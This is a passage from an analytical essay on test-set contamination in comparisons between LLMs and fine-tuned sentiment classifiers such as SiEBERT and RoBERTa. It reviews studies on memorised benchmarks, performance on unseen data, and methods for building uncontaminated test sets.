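SiEBERT's training history supports the suspicion. Hartmann (2021) announced the model in *New Release*, writing that it was "fine-tuned and evaluated on 15 data sets". In *You Shall Know a Tool by the Traces it Leaves*, Baumartz, Bagci and colleagues (2024) list the sources of those datasets, including the IMDB dataset, Yelp, and a 2007 collection by Blitzer and colleagues with Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods. Krugmann and Hartmann's older datasets include four with almost the same names as these sources. They took most of their datasets from *More than a Feeling*, a 2023 study by Hartmann and colleagues, and acknowledge that training on many review datasets probably explains SiEBERT's high scores.

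This establishes task contamination, which is how a specialised model learns, but it doesn't establish that SiEBERT trained on the particular reviews in the test. Developers normally set aside part of each dataset for evaluation, and SiEBERT would not have trained on a sample drawn from that part. Krugmann and Hartmann do not say which part their 200 reviews came from.

SiEBERT's answers matched the labels on all 200 electronics reviews and all 200 DVD reviews. As on IMDB, wrong labels should keep even a model that judges every review correctly below 100%. If 1% of the labels were wrong, such a model would have about a 1.8% chance (0.99⁴⁰⁰) of matching all 400 without having seen them. If 3% were wrong, the chance would be about one in 200,000. The real error rate for these two datasets may be lower, and a model can sometimes predict a wrong label from a pattern in the errors. Even so, the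 most likely explanation for two perfect scores is that many or all of these reviews were in SiEBERT's fine-tuning data.

A comparison with ordinary RoBERTa also suggests that some of SiEBERT's scores are inflated. Krugmann and Hartmann list the earlier study's results for RoBERTa models fine-tuned in the usual way, which scored 92.8% on electronics and 91.0% on DVDs, compared with SiEBERT's 100% on both. The scores were much closer on other datasets. RoBERTa scored 95.9% on a mixed set of Amazon reviews and 97.0% on Yelp, while SiEBERT scored 96.5% and 98.5%. SiEBERT had learned from many more reviews, which might improve its accuracy most where a dataset is small, so the difference may not all be inflation. The earlier study may also have tested RoBERTa on different reviews from the same datasets.

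Whether GPT-4 scores higher than a specialised model depends on which specialised model is chosen. On the 15 older datasets, SiEBERT averaged 96.0%, GPT-4 93.1% and RoBERTa 92.0%. If about three quarters of SiEBERT's four-point advantage over RoBERTa came from training on the test reviews, and GPT-4's score was not inflated, SiEBERT and GPT-4 would be about level without that contamination. It isn't possible to tell from Krugmann and Hartmann's figures whether the true share is higher or lower.

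### How new the headphone reviews are

Krugmann and Hartmann treat the headphone reviews as newer than the LLMs' training data. This is doubtful for Llama 2, since they report that its pretraining data ran to September 2022 and some of its tuning data to July 2023. The headphone dataset appeared on the data-sharing site Kaggle in 2022, and its reviews must have been on Amazon before that. Llama 2's training data could therefore include the original pages, with their star ratings. The GPT models' training data ended earlier, but the dataset may also contain reviews from earlier years.

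Hartmann announced SiEBERT in May 2021, so its developers cannot have fine-tuned it on a dataset from 2022. Any error in the dating would therefore favour the LLMs on the headphone reviews and make the estimate of SiEBERT's excess inflation too large. For example, if one point of GPT-4's headphone score came from exposure to the reviews, the estimate would fall from 6.0 to 5.0.

### A mistaken record and a borrowed teacher

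SiEBERT's training data are at least partly documented, but specialised models can also gain an undeserved advantage in less visible ways. If a researcher copies a specialised model's score from the literature, any such advantage carries over into the new comparison.

An inflated score can change which model appears better, whether the cause is contamination or an evaluation mistake. Thongtan and Phienthrakul reported a record of 97.42% on IMDB, which other researchers later corrected to 93.68% after finding an evaluation mistake. In *LlamBERT*, Csanády, Muzsai and colleagues (2024) measured GPT-4's zero-shot accuracy on all 25,000 IMDB test reviews at 96.40%, which is 1.0 point below the original record but 2.7 points above the corrected one.

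*LlamBERT* itself describes a newer complication, in which an LLM supplies the labels that the specialised model learns from. The method is meant for organisations with a large collection of unlabelled text:

1. Llama 2 labels a sample of the texts, following an instruction.
2. The researchers discard any reply that isn't one of the permitted labels.
3. They fine-tune a BERT-type model on the remaining texts and labels.
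4. The fine-tuned model, which is far cheaper to run, labels the rest.

Csanády and colleagues tried this on IMDB's training split with RoBERTa-Large as the specialised model. They also used the dataset's 50,000 reviews without labels.

| Model | Labels used for fine-tuning | IMDB test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B) | none (zero-shot) | 95.39% |
| GPT-4 | none (zero-shot) | 96.40% |
| RoBERTa-Large | Llama 2's, training split | 94.83% |
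| RoBERTa-Large | Llama 2's, training split and extra reviews | 94.98% |
| RoBERTa-Large | original, training split | 96.54% |
| RoBERTa-Large | Llama 2's on extra reviews, then original | 96.68% |

When an LLM labels the training data for a specialised model, contamination in the LLM can also affect the specialised model's results. If Llama 2 remembered some of IMDB's original labels, it would label IMDB reviews more accurately than a company's own reviews, and a specialised model trained on its labels would perform better on IMDB than in practice. Checking the specialised model's training files would not reveal the cause, because they contain only reviews from the training split.

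There is little sign that Llama 2 memorised the training labels alone. It disagreed with 4.61% of the original labels in the training split and had the same error rate on the test split. If it had memorised only the training labels, it should have done better on the training split. The match doesn't rule out equal exposure to both splits, which is a real possibility when they come in one download.

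Csanády and colleagues' second experiment is a better check because they made the labels themselves, so Llama 2 could not have memorised them. They marked 2,000 anatomical terms from a medical vocabulary as related to the nervous system or not, and used half for training and half for testing. RoBERTa-Large scored 95.0% after training on the 1,000 human labels and 96.0% after training on 10,000 labels from Llama 2. So the method can work when the language model has not memorised the answers, although this result is not direct evidence about film reviews.

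A comparison between an LLM and a model trained on its labels is also weakened because the two models share mistakes. When Csanády and colleagues deliberately mislabelled random training reviews, RoBERTa-Large still performed well. Llama 2's wrong labels did more harm, presumably because they followed a pattern that RoBERTa-Large could learn. RoBERTa-Large's score of 94.83% therefore partly reflects Llama 2's performance.

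A little inflation could also change the ranking at the top of the table. GPT-4 trails RoBERTa-Large with the original labels by 0.14 points, or 35 reviews out of 25,000. By the formula for remembered labels, inflation = r × (1 − a), GPT-4 could gain that much by remembering the labels of about 4% of the test reviews. Many of the reviews that could decide the ranking have no clear answer. When people reread 100 reviews that the best RoBERTa-Large model had "missed", they agreed with the model on 39 and with the original label on 32, and found the other 29 mixed or neutral.

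Differences in procedure can change scores more than either effect. GPT-4 scored 96.40% on IMDB in this study and 88.5% in Sun and colleagues' comparison, where the prompt also included examples. Both tests used GPT-4 and the same dataset, so a difference in exposure can't plausibly explain the eight-point gap. Most of the gap must come from differences in the prompts, the model versions or the choice of reviews.

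### Comparisons that protect only one side

Researchers who compare the two kinds of model usually keep the test data out of the specialised model's training data, as is standard in fine-tuning, but this doesn't affect what an LLM's developer collected years earlier.

Bucher and Martini (2024), in *Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models*, compared five fine-tuned models with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on four political science tasks. For each task, they held back 200 items to test the fine-tuned models. They also merged tweets with identical text, which keeps exact copies of test tweets out of the training split. They had the LLMs label the complete datasets, reasoning that a zero-shot model needs no training split. Their description of the method does not mention checking whether the LLMs had already seen the data, most of which came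 from earlier published studies.

This gap is less of a problem for their main conclusion, because the fine-tuned models won on every task and any exposure of the LLMs to the test data would have made those wins look smaller than they really were. On tweets about a US Supreme Court nomination, for example, the best fine-tuned model was right 94% of the time and the best LLM 61%.

Other weaknesses are more serious. For sentiment in *New York Times* coverage of the economy, the best fine-tuned models got 92% right and GPT-4 got 87%. The published margin of 0.01 or 0.02 for the fine-tuned models covers only the variation between three training runs. The sampling error from 200 test items is about 1.9 points. Combined with GPT-4's own error, this gives the five-point difference a standard error of about 2.1 points. The results for detecting anger in German political texts look wrong. The three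 LLMs scored between 15% and 20% on a task with two possible answers, so reversing every answer would have given 80% to 85%. If the models kept to the two permitted labels, someone may have swapped the codes.

A more recent comparison, *ELECTRA and GPT-4o* (2025), has the same imbalance in a setting closer to consumer reviews. ELECTRA is another BERT-type model. The researchers combined film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the source of SST-2 and SST-5, with business reviews from a 2021 dataset called DynaSent, and split them into 102,097 training, 5,421 validation and 6,530 test examples. This split controls which examples ELECTRA was fine-tuned on, but not which ones GPT-4o had already been trained on. The version of GPT-4o they used dates from August 2024, when the film reviews had been public for 11 years and DynaSent for three. Dodge and colleagues had already found 11%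 of the SST-2 test snippets in C4, so some exposure to the film reviews is likely. That exposure could partly explain a result in which GPT-4o matched or beat ELECTRA, but would not easily explain a win for ELECTRA.

### When broad exposure is a real advantage

A defender of LLMs could reply that this advantage is fair. An LLM is good at judging reviews because it was trained on millions of them, and a company that uses the model benefits from that training. Removing the advantage from the comparison would be like discounting a doctor's diagnosis because she had seen many patients.

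Most of this argument is already built into the gap formula. Inflation covers only the gain from exposure to the test set, and whatever an LLM learned from other reviews counts towards its score without exposure. The disagreement is therefore about how much of an LLM's benchmark score carries over to reviews it has not seen. In Krugmann and Hartmann's figures, GPT-4 lost one point between the electronics and the headphone reviews, so nearly all of its score carried over. The same argument applies to SiEBERT, because training on 15 datasets is also broad exposure, and it brought SiEBERT to 93.0% on the headphone reviews. The argument does not cover the seven points SiEBERT lost.

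Some knowledge falls between memory of the test reviews and general skill at classifying reviews. An LLM may have learned from anywhere on the web that critics hated a film, and could use this to predict the verdict of an ambiguous review. A specialised model trained only on IMDB's training split can't do this, because the training and test splits share no films. Knowing a film's reputation would also help with new reviews of that film, but not with reviews of a film or product released after the training cut-off, which is often what a company wants to know about.

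Broad exposure also helps less with unfamiliar kinds of text and task. Krugmann and Hartmann found that, with other features held constant, the LLMs' odds of labelling a tweet correctly were about 65% lower than for a product review. They suggest that developers favour cleaner text in training, but tweets may simply be harder, since the fine-tuned models often did worse on them too. Bucher and Martini argue that an LLM performs well only if it has seen enough examples of the task during training. This fits their results, in which GPT-4 scored 87% on sentiment in economic news but 58% on whether tweets supported the court nomination. The best fine-tuned model did slightly better on the tweets than on the news, so the tweets were not inherently harder. But Bucher and Martini did not measure the LLMs' exposure to either task, and a poor prompt could have produced the same pattern.

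An LLM's skill with reviews probably also depends on the many star ratings that reviewers have published. A shop that wants to sort product reviews can benefit from those ratings without labelling any reviews itself. A company that wants to send each complaint to the right department has no such public labels, so it can infer very little from an LLM's score on IMDB or Yelp about how well the LLM would do this.

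## What do comparisons on unseen data show?

If an LLM owes part of its benchmark score to exposure, it should perform less well relative to a specialised model on data it has not seen. Few researchers have tested this by including a specialised model in the comparison. The largest study covers models released between 2020 and 2023, all long out of date, and the most direct one uses tables of numbers instead of text. In newer comparisons, the texts were often public even where the labels were new, and the specialised model was often trained on a different kind of text from the test data.

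### Old and new datasets in the GPT-3 years

Li and Flanigan tested 12 LLMs on 16 classification datasets. Five of the models were from OpenAI's GPT-3 series, the latest being GPT-3.5 from March 2023, and seven were open models such as GPT-J, OPT and Meta's first LLaMA. Nine datasets came out between 2009 and 2019, and seven between 2021 and 2023. In 136 of the 192 model-dataset pairs, the dataset was older than the model's training cut-off, so the model could have trained on it. In the other 56, the dataset came out after the cut-off.

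Accuracies on such different datasets are hard to average, so the researchers asked only whether a model beat the majority baseline. This is the score of a program that gives every item the dataset's most common label. It is 50.9% on SST-2, for example, but 72.8% on CREPE, a set of questions that may contain false assumptions. With ties counted as failures, the accuracies in the paper's appendix give these totals:

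| Prompt | Dataset older than cut-off: model beat baseline | Dataset newer than cut-off: model beat baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 67 of 136 (49%) | 7 of 56 (13%) |
| Few-shot | 91 of 136 (67%) | 12 of 56 (21%) |

Li and Flanigan report that the difference is statistically significant at the 99% level. That overstates the certainty a little, because the 192 pairings involve only 16 datasets and several closely related models. The pooled totals may also exaggerate the gap, because models with earlier cut-offs have more datasets released after them. The four models with the earliest cut-offs account for half of the 56 later pairings, and two of them, the original GPT-3 and an open model called Fairseq MoE, had the lowest average zero-shot accuracy of the 12 models. But the difference was still significant at the 95% level when Li and Flanigan compared each model's results on older datasets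 with its own results on newer ones.

Because newer datasets might be harder, the researchers left out tasks known to be difficult for LLMs, such as the mathematics problems of GSM8K. They then compared a fine-tuned model's accuracy on each remaining dataset with the dataset's release year. A drop in accuracy over the years would suggest that the tasks had become harder, but there was no drop. The release year explained 0.1% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.001).

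This check covers only one kind of difficulty. A fine-tuned model can learn an odd set of labels from examples, while a zero-shot model has to understand them from the instruction. In FOMC, one of the newer datasets, the task is to classify statements from the US central bank as "hawkish" or "dovish". A task like that could be easy to learn from examples but hard to do from a one-line prompt.

### Unusable answers

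Some scores are too low to reflect a model's judgment. The original GPT-3 scored 0.3% on SST-2 zero-shot, where guessing would give about 50%, and 91.7% with worked examples in the prompt. It could evidently recognise a favourable review but, without examples, did not answer in the required form. On NewsMTSC, a dataset about sentiment towards people and organisations in political news, six of the seven open models scored about 5% or less zero-shot on one of the two test sets.

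Few-shot results avoid much of this problem. For SST-2 and the same NewsMTSC test set, they were:

| Model | Could it have trained on NewsMTSC? | SST-2 | NewsMTSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority baseline | – | 50.9% | 50.7% |
| GPT-3 (original) | No | 91.7% | 40.0% |
| text-davinci-001 | No | 92.7% | 43.2% |
| text-davinci-002 | Yes | 92.2% | 61.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | 90.1% | 70.7% |
| GPT-J | No | 79.5% | 36.7% |
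| OPT | Yes | 87.4% | 24.1% |
| LLaMA | Yes | 93.6% | 48.3% |

In OpenAI's series, accuracy on the news dataset, NewsMTSC, jumped with the first model whose training cut-off came after the dataset's release. The open models show no such jump. OPT did worse on NewsMTSC than GPT-J, even though only OPT could have trained on it, and LLaMA stayed below the baseline. OpenAI's later models may have improved because of exposure to the dataset, but they had also had more instruction tuning.

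Li and Flanigan argue against that second explanation because better instruction-following should have helped on both older and newer datasets. Between text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, however, zero-shot performance rose on the older datasets and fell on the newer ones. The few-shot results support this argument less, because accuracy rose on five of the seven newer datasets, although three of those five predated text-davinci-002's cut-off.

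A small amount of task contamination can also help a model without teaching it much about the task. Alpaca is a version of LLaMA tuned on data that included eight SST-2-style examples. It scored 87.3% on SST-2 zero-shot, compared with 57.8% for LLaMA. With worked examples in the prompt, the two models scored almost the same, at 93.2% and 93.6%. LLaMA could already judge film reviews, so the tuning probably taught Alpaca how to answer.

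### One success in 51

The study's researchers asked each model to produce examples of each task, and treated success as a sign that the model had seen the task in training. The best-known result comes from the 51 pairings of model and dataset in which the dataset was newer than the model's training cut-off and the model produced no examples. The model beat the majority baseline by a statistically significant margin in only one of these pairings.

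The selection makes this result look worse for LLMs than it is. The examples did not have to match anything in the dataset, so a capable model might have invented them, and a capable model is also more likely to do well on the task. The five pairings the researchers excluded because of such examples all involved OpenAI's later models and include some of the best results on newer datasets. For instance, GPT-3.5 scored 59.5% zero-shot on FOMC, against a baseline of 49.4%.

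The exclusion may still have been right in that case. FOMC's creators had tested GPT-3 models on their data before releasing it, and Li and Flanigan suggest that OpenAI may have used those prompts in later training. A model may therefore have seen data released after its training cut-off. The texts in a dataset can also be much older than the dataset itself.

For a separate task, writing database queries, the researchers counted how many of a benchmark's queries each model reproduced exactly. Across the models, this count correlated with accuracy at 0.88. They note that the correlation doesn't show how much of the accuracy came from contamination, since a better model might score higher on both measures.

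The study is good evidence that old benchmarks overstated the zero-shot ability of LLMs from 2020 to 2023. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because some models failed on new datasets by not giving a usable answer. The study did not rank LLMs against specialised models, but the fine-tuned model's steady accuracy suggests that the LLMs compared worse with it on newer datasets.

### Famous and novel tables

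*Elephants Never Forget* (Bordt, Nori and colleagues, 2024) compares LLMs with specialised models on both famous and novel tabular datasets. In the Titanic dataset, for example, each row describes a passenger, and the model has to predict whether the passenger survived. The specialised models are logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of the columns, and gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. Neither is pretrained, so neither can have learned the answers from the web.

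The training data of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 clearly included the five famous datasets in the comparison. Both models could continue the opening rows of each dataset, and they showed signs of having memorised random rows from all of them except Adult, a table of personal details and incomes. Given the first few rows of Iris, a set of 150 flower measurements, GPT-4 could write out the rest.

The researchers gave each LLM 20 labelled rows in the prompt and presented every dataset in several versions. The "perturbed" version slightly changed some digits and obscured names and ID numbers. The next version also renamed the columns, rounded the numbers and removed the dataset's name from the prompt, all without changing what the data meant. GPT-4's accuracy fell with each step:

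| Famous dataset | GPT-4, original | GPT-4, perturbed | GPT-4, reworded | Logistic regression | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | 96% | 82% | 80% | 79% | 80% |
| Adult | 81% | 81% | 79% | 86% | 87% |
| Diabetes | 74% | 73% | 73% | 78% | 75% |
| Wine | 96% | 95% | 87% | 98% | 96% |
| Iris | 99% | 95% | 95% | 97% | 95% |
| Average | 89.2% | 85.2% | 82.8% | 87.6% | 86.6% |

GPT-4 led logistic regression by an average of 1.6 points on the original tables but trailed it by 4.8 on the reworded ones. The original lead came entirely from Titanic, where obscuring names and changing digits lowered GPT-4's score by 14 points, presumably because it had recognised individual passengers. According to the paper's text, GPT-4 beat logistic regression on three of the five original datasets, but its table shows this for only two, Titanic and Iris.

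Rewording could have hurt GPT-4 simply by making the tables harder to understand. The novel datasets serve as a control, and on those the changes did no harm:

| Novel dataset | GPT-4, original | GPT-4, reworded | GPT-4, no column names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, 2022 US survey | 78% | 77% | 57% |
| Travel, 2022 US survey | 62% | 65% | 48% |
| FICO credit data | 67% | 68% | 59% |
| Intensive-care patients | 69% | 71% | 55% |

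GPT-4 did not beat logistic regression on any of the five novel datasets (the fifth was an invented dataset called "Spaceship Titanic"). Bordt and colleagues write that without a check for memorisation, they might have wrongly concluded that GPT-4 often outperforms traditional methods.

The last column also supports the defenders of LLMs. It shows GPT-4's accuracy after the researchers replaced the column names with "X1", "X2" and so on and put all the numbers on a common scale. Accuracy was 9 to 20 points lower than on the reworded version, so much of GPT-4's success on new tables came from knowing what income, age or blood pressure usually implies. GPT-4 gained that knowledge in pretraining, and it helped on data the model had apparently never memorised.

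The "novel" datasets may not all have been new to GPT-4, because the version behind these figures had training data up to December 2023, after most of them had appeared. The evidence that it had not seen them is that it could not recite them, and that versions with a 2021 cut-off gave the same results on the recitation tests. Limited trials with an older version also gave similar accuracy. If GPT-4 had seen some of the novel tables without memorising them, this still did not help it enough to beat logistic regression.

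An experiment with stock indices separated old and new data more cleanly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 received an index's values for 20 days and had to predict the next day's. GPT-4's typical error on the NASDAQ index was 0.07% for 2020, which was before its cut-off and which it had seen, and 1.30% for 2022, which it had not. Repeating the previous day's value would have done better in 2022, with an error of 1.20%. Memory should matter much less in sentiment analysis, where models are already accurate without it.

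### New texts in 2023

Some research groups in 2023 chose texts partly because the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, included tweets from January 2023, which were newer than ChatGPT's training data. The study compared ChatGPT with paid human workers, so its success is weak evidence of how it would compare with a fine-tuned classifier. Pangakis, Wolken and Fasching, in *Automated Annotation with Generative AI Requires Validation*, used datasets with restricted access, which a web crawler could not easily have collected. GPT-4 agreed well with the human labels on some tasks and poorly on others.

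Pelrine and colleagues address the question more directly in *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation*. They built LIAR-New, a set of political claims from after GPT-4's main training cut-off, and their specialised models included RoBERTa-Large. They report that GPT-4 could outperform earlier methods in several settings. But new data adds a problem in fact-checking, because a model can misjudge a claim if it doesn't know about recent events. That rarely matters when judging whether a review is favourable.

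### Health forums

Later LLMs do much better on new labelling tasks than GPT-3-era models. In *The Promise of Large Language Models in Digital Health*, Li, Karampatakis and colleagues (2025) took 200 posts from each of two British online communities for people with lung conditions. Five experts labelled each post as positive, neutral or negative, and the majority label was final. The study tested LLMs including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3, Meta's Llama 3.1 and two DeepSeek models. It compared them with four versions of BioBERT, a BERT model pretrained on biomedical text, and three older programs that score texts with word lists.

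| Community | LLMs | BioBERT and word lists | Always "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma + Lung UK | 81–88% | 48–61% | 52.5% |
| British Lung Foundation | 82–89% | 57–72% | 68.5% |

The last column shows the majority baseline, calculated from the published recall figures. Every LLM beat it by more than 12 points, whereas the models in Li and Flanigan's study seldom beat the majority baseline on newer datasets. With 200 posts, the standard error of an LLM's accuracy is about 2.5 points, so chance can't explain the LLMs' leads over the baseline.

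Any of the LLMs may have trained on the posts, which were public and came from communities whose archives go back to 2006 and 2012. But forum posts carry no star ratings, and the researchers' own experts supplied the labels, so the LLMs could have trained on the text at most, without the labels. In Dubey's experiments, that kind of exposure made almost no difference to accuracy.

A bigger problem with the comparison is that Li and colleagues fine-tuned BioBERT on tweets, some of them about Covid-19 and labelled by software, and not on any forum posts. The LLMs' prompts, by contrast, included the experts' labelling rules. On the British Lung Foundation posts, even the best BioBERT model scored only about four points higher than always answering "positive" would have. A BERT model fine-tuned on a few thousand labelled forum posts might have done far better, but the researchers had only a few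 hundred. Labelled data is often this scarce in medicine, and in such cases the LLM's advantage is real.

Some of the detailed results also look wrong. Two BioBERT models fine-tuned on different tweets have identical precision and recall throughout, and some programs have the same figures for both communities. These are probably copying mistakes. They make the exact scores of the weaker models doubtful, but the LLMs lead by so much that they would probably still be ahead after a correction.

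### Product surveys

Another recent study used texts that are more likely to have been new to the LLMs. *Evaluating LLM Usage for Efficient and Explainable Numerical and Classified Implicit Sentiment* (Weitl-Harms and Hastings, 2026) used 106 responses to surveys about a game for programming students and a program that gives advice on grasshopper infestations. Each respondent picked five adjectives, such as "fun" or "confusing", and could explain each choice. The surveys ran between 2009 and 2021 and were anonymous, so web crawlers probably never collected most of the responses, though earlier papers about the two programs may have quoted some.

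Three people, two of them the researchers themselves, gave each response a score from 0 (most negative) to 1 (most positive). The models did the same. The specialised model was a version of RoBERTa fine-tuned to judge the sentiment of tweets. The table shows how closely each model's scores tracked the human average, where a correlation of 1 is a perfect match:

| Model | Programming game (50 responses) | Grasshopper adviser (56 responses) |
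|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| RoBERTa (tweets) | 0.84 | 0.89 |

The LLMs mostly led, but by less than in the health forums, and GPT-4 did worse than RoBERTa on one survey. Weitl-Harms and Hastings conclude that the LLMs' results were "statistically significant" and RoBERTa's were not, but they use the phrase to mean that a test found no difference between a model's average score and the human average. A model could pass such a test while misjudging many individual responses, so the correlations are more informative.

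GPT-4o correctly classified 94% of the 50 responses about the game as positive, neutral or negative. Thirty-eight were positive, so always answering "positive" would have scored 76%. As with the health forums, the LLM did well on newly labelled text, but the specialised model it was compared with had been trained on a different kind of text.

### Fine-tuned models on their own ground

The result reverses when the specialised model has been trained on examples of the task being tested. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) compares nine models on 2,000 descriptions of violent events from the Global Terrorism Database. The three fine-tuned models scored between 72.9% and 79.7%. ConfliBERT, a BERT model for texts about conflict, scored highest with only 110 million parameters. The best commercial LLM, Google's Gemini Flash, scored 65.9% zero-shot, and the open LLMs did worse.

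In the paper's results, Gemini Flash made 1.7 times as many errors as ConfliBERT and 1.3 times as many as the weakest fine-tuned model. The paper overstates this gap when it describes the LLM's error rate as roughly twice that of the fine-tuned models. The fine-tuned models are still clearly ahead, since the standard error of each score is only about one point.

This was not a test on unseen data. The database has been available for many years, and the LLMs may have trained on its descriptions or on news reports of the same events. But exposure can't explain why the LLM lost, and the fine-tuned models' lead might be larger on new events, as long as these resembled the events those models had learned from.

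Klähn, Borst-Graetz and Burghardt (2025) found both patterns in *From dictionaries to LLMs*. They tested zero-shot LLMs, ready-made fine-tuned models and word lists on 11 public German datasets of tweets, reviews and historical texts. The researchers acknowledge that developers often include public benchmarks in training data, so the datasets cannot be treated as unseen by the LLMs. The tweet and review datasets were not unseen by the fine-tuned models either, because those models' training data overlapped with them.

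Llama 3.1 70B, the best LLM, averaged about 97% of the best published score across the datasets. It did much worse on GermEval, a set of social media posts about the German railway company, where it scored 63.7% and the best published fine-tuned model scored 85.1%. Llama scored this low even though GermEval had been public since 2017 and may have been in its training data. Specialised training also gave better results than the LLMs on a set of sentences from a Berlin stock-exchange newspaper of 1872 to 1930.

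The ready-made fine-tuned models, however, performed poorly on historical texts. They were trained on modern tweets and reviews, and in an earlier study by the same group, even a small zero-shot model beat them on literature and old newspapers. Those texts are the closest the study has to unseen data for the specialised models, and the advantage of fine-tuning largely disappeared on them.

### Which side loses ground on new data

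Across these comparisons, the specialised model's training predicts the winner better than the LLM's possible exposure does:

| Comparison | Were the data new to the LLM? | Specialised model learned from | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel tables | Probably | The same dataset | Specialised model |
| Health forums | Labels only | Tweets | LLMs |
| Product surveys | Probably | Tweets | Most LLMs |
| Conflict events | Probably not | The same database | Specialised models |
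| German railway posts | Probably not | The same dataset | Specialised model |
| German historical texts | Uncertain | Modern tweets and reviews | Zero-shot models |

The specialised model won all three comparisons in which it had labelled examples from the same source as the test. It lost the other three, apart from GPT-4's poor result on one product survey. Six comparisons are too few to establish a rule, and none used the strongest LLMs of 2026. But the table suggests that results on new text also depend on whether the specialised model has such labelled examples. An LLM's win on new text therefore doesn't prove that contamination never mattered, and a loss doesn't prove that its earlier wins came from memory.

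To isolate the effect of exposure, researchers have to test the same models on old and new data of the same kind. Only two of the comparisons with specialised models come close to this, and their results point in opposite directions. On tabular data, GPT-4 led logistic regression on average across the famous datasets but never beat it on the novel ones. In Krugmann and Hartmann's test on headphone reviews, the specialised model, SiEBERT, lost its lead. This difference is consistent with how the models were trained, since logistic regression had no earlier training to benefit from, while SiEBERT had probably trained on many of the older reviews.

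## How can a test set be built that no model has seen?

To get test items that are new to every model in a comparison, researchers can collect texts written after the models' training cut-offs, use unpublished texts, pay people to write new ones, or rewrite an old benchmark.

| Source of test items | Removes | Leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews written after every cut-off | Exposure to the test texts and labels | Task contamination | Loses its value as newer models appear |
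| Unpublished texts, such as internal surveys | The same, until the texts leak | Task contamination | Outsiders can't check the results |
| Newly written items | The same, until the items leak | Task contamination | Money, and a weaker likeness to real reviews |
| Rewritten old items | Part of the benefit of remembering the exact wording | Memory of the content and label, task contamination | Rewriting can change the right answer |

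None of these options removes task contamination. The LLM may still have been trained on labelled examples of the same task, so a good score on new reviews doesn't show that it could do the task without them.

In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) distinguish five routes by which answers can reach a model, and argue that keeping a test set private closes only one of them, the leak of the items themselves. A model may still have trained on the material the items came from. For example, if a researcher copies reviews from Amazon and keeps the file private, the reviews and their star ratings are still on Amazon's website. A model may also have learned the general pattern of the items, have trained on news of an event it is supposed to predict, or find the answers on the web during the test.

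### What new data cost

Data created after a training cutoff are certain to be unseen only by models that already exist. *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers have to keep collecting data as newer models appear, and that testing a closed model even once may give the data to its provider. Constantly replacing the test data also makes it hard to track progress over several years, because each year's models are tested on different data.

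If the test data is private, somebody trustworthy has to run every model. Developers must either give that person their model's weights, which companies rarely want to do, or have the test items sent through their servers. One compromise, used by some benchmarks, is to publish the questions and hide the answers behind a leaderboard. Jacovi and colleagues looked at five such leaderboards and found that, on average, 4.2 models had used the dataset without submitting results. Hiding the answers would achieve little for reviews, since anyone can tell from reading a review whether it is favourable.

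Writing new test items can be very expensive. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 448 questions of GPQA cost over $120,000, or about $270 each. A product review would cost far less, but a paid writer pretending to be a disappointed customer may not write as a real one would.

In some fields, a program can generate the test items. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical physics calculations, generates its 1,200 test items from a secret key, and a new key produces a new test set if the old one leaks. This works for calculations because the program can also compute the answers. Reviews generated from templates would mostly test whether a model recognises the templates.

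### Rewriting old reviews

Rewriting is the cheapest option, and *CLEAN-EVAL* (2023) reports results for film reviews. The method has three steps:

1. A version of GPT-3 paraphrases each test item in several ways, and also translates it into other languages and back.
2. The same model discards versions whose meaning has changed.
3. The researchers keep the version that is least similar to the original on BLEURT, an automatic similarity score.

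The researchers contaminated models on purpose, either by putting the test item and its answer in the prompt or by fine-tuning on the test items. If the method worked perfectly, the last two columns of the table below would match.

| Test | Contaminated, original items | Uncontaminated | Contaminated, rewritten items |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, answer in GPT-3's prompt | 95.7% | 89.0% | 85.3% |
| SST-2, answer in GPT-3's prompt | 90.7% | 80.0% | 78.0% |
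| IMDB, fine-tuned Llama 2 (7B) | 97.3% | 94.0% | 95.3% |

The scores on rewritten items are closer to the uncontaminated scores, but they are too low in two cases and too high in the third. Judging from the percentages, each score comes from about 300 items, so differences of one or two points mean little. A bigger problem for IMDB is that the researchers rewrote at most the first three sentences of long texts, which left most of a long review unchanged.

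Sun and colleagues tested this method and 19 others on ten models and five benchmarks, none of them about sentiment. They argue that comparing average scores is not enough, because a rewritten test could produce the right average while the model gets different questions right. They use two measures instead:

- **Fidelity** is the share of questions on which an uncontaminated model gets the same result, right or wrong, before and after the rewriting.
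- **Resistance** is the share of rewritten questions on which a model gets the same result before and after training on the original questions.

These are some of the results on MMLU after heavy contamination:

| Strategy | Fidelity | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 100% | 85.2% |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 93.5% | 85.9% |
| Clean-Eval | 88.1% | 86.1% |
| MPA (six kinds of change combined) | 68.6% | 88.9% |
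| New analytical questions on the same concepts | 66.6% | 96.4% |

Contamination changed the result on 14.8% of the questions when they were not rewritten. Rewriting them with Clean-Eval reduced this only to 13.9%, and the rewriting itself changed an uncontaminated model's result on 11.9% of the questions. No strategy that kept the questions' meaning was significantly more resistant to contamination than the unchanged test on all five benchmarks. None of the 20 strategies both resisted contamination well and kept an uncontaminated model's results largely the same.

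Some of the models this study treated as uncontaminated may have seen the test items. Sun and colleagues chose models that passed three detection tests, including Min-K% and the item-order test, which often miss exposure. None of the models could have seen RepliQA, a reading test about invented people and places, because it came out too recently. Clean-Eval worked better on RepliQA, raising resistance from 59.7% to 73.1%.

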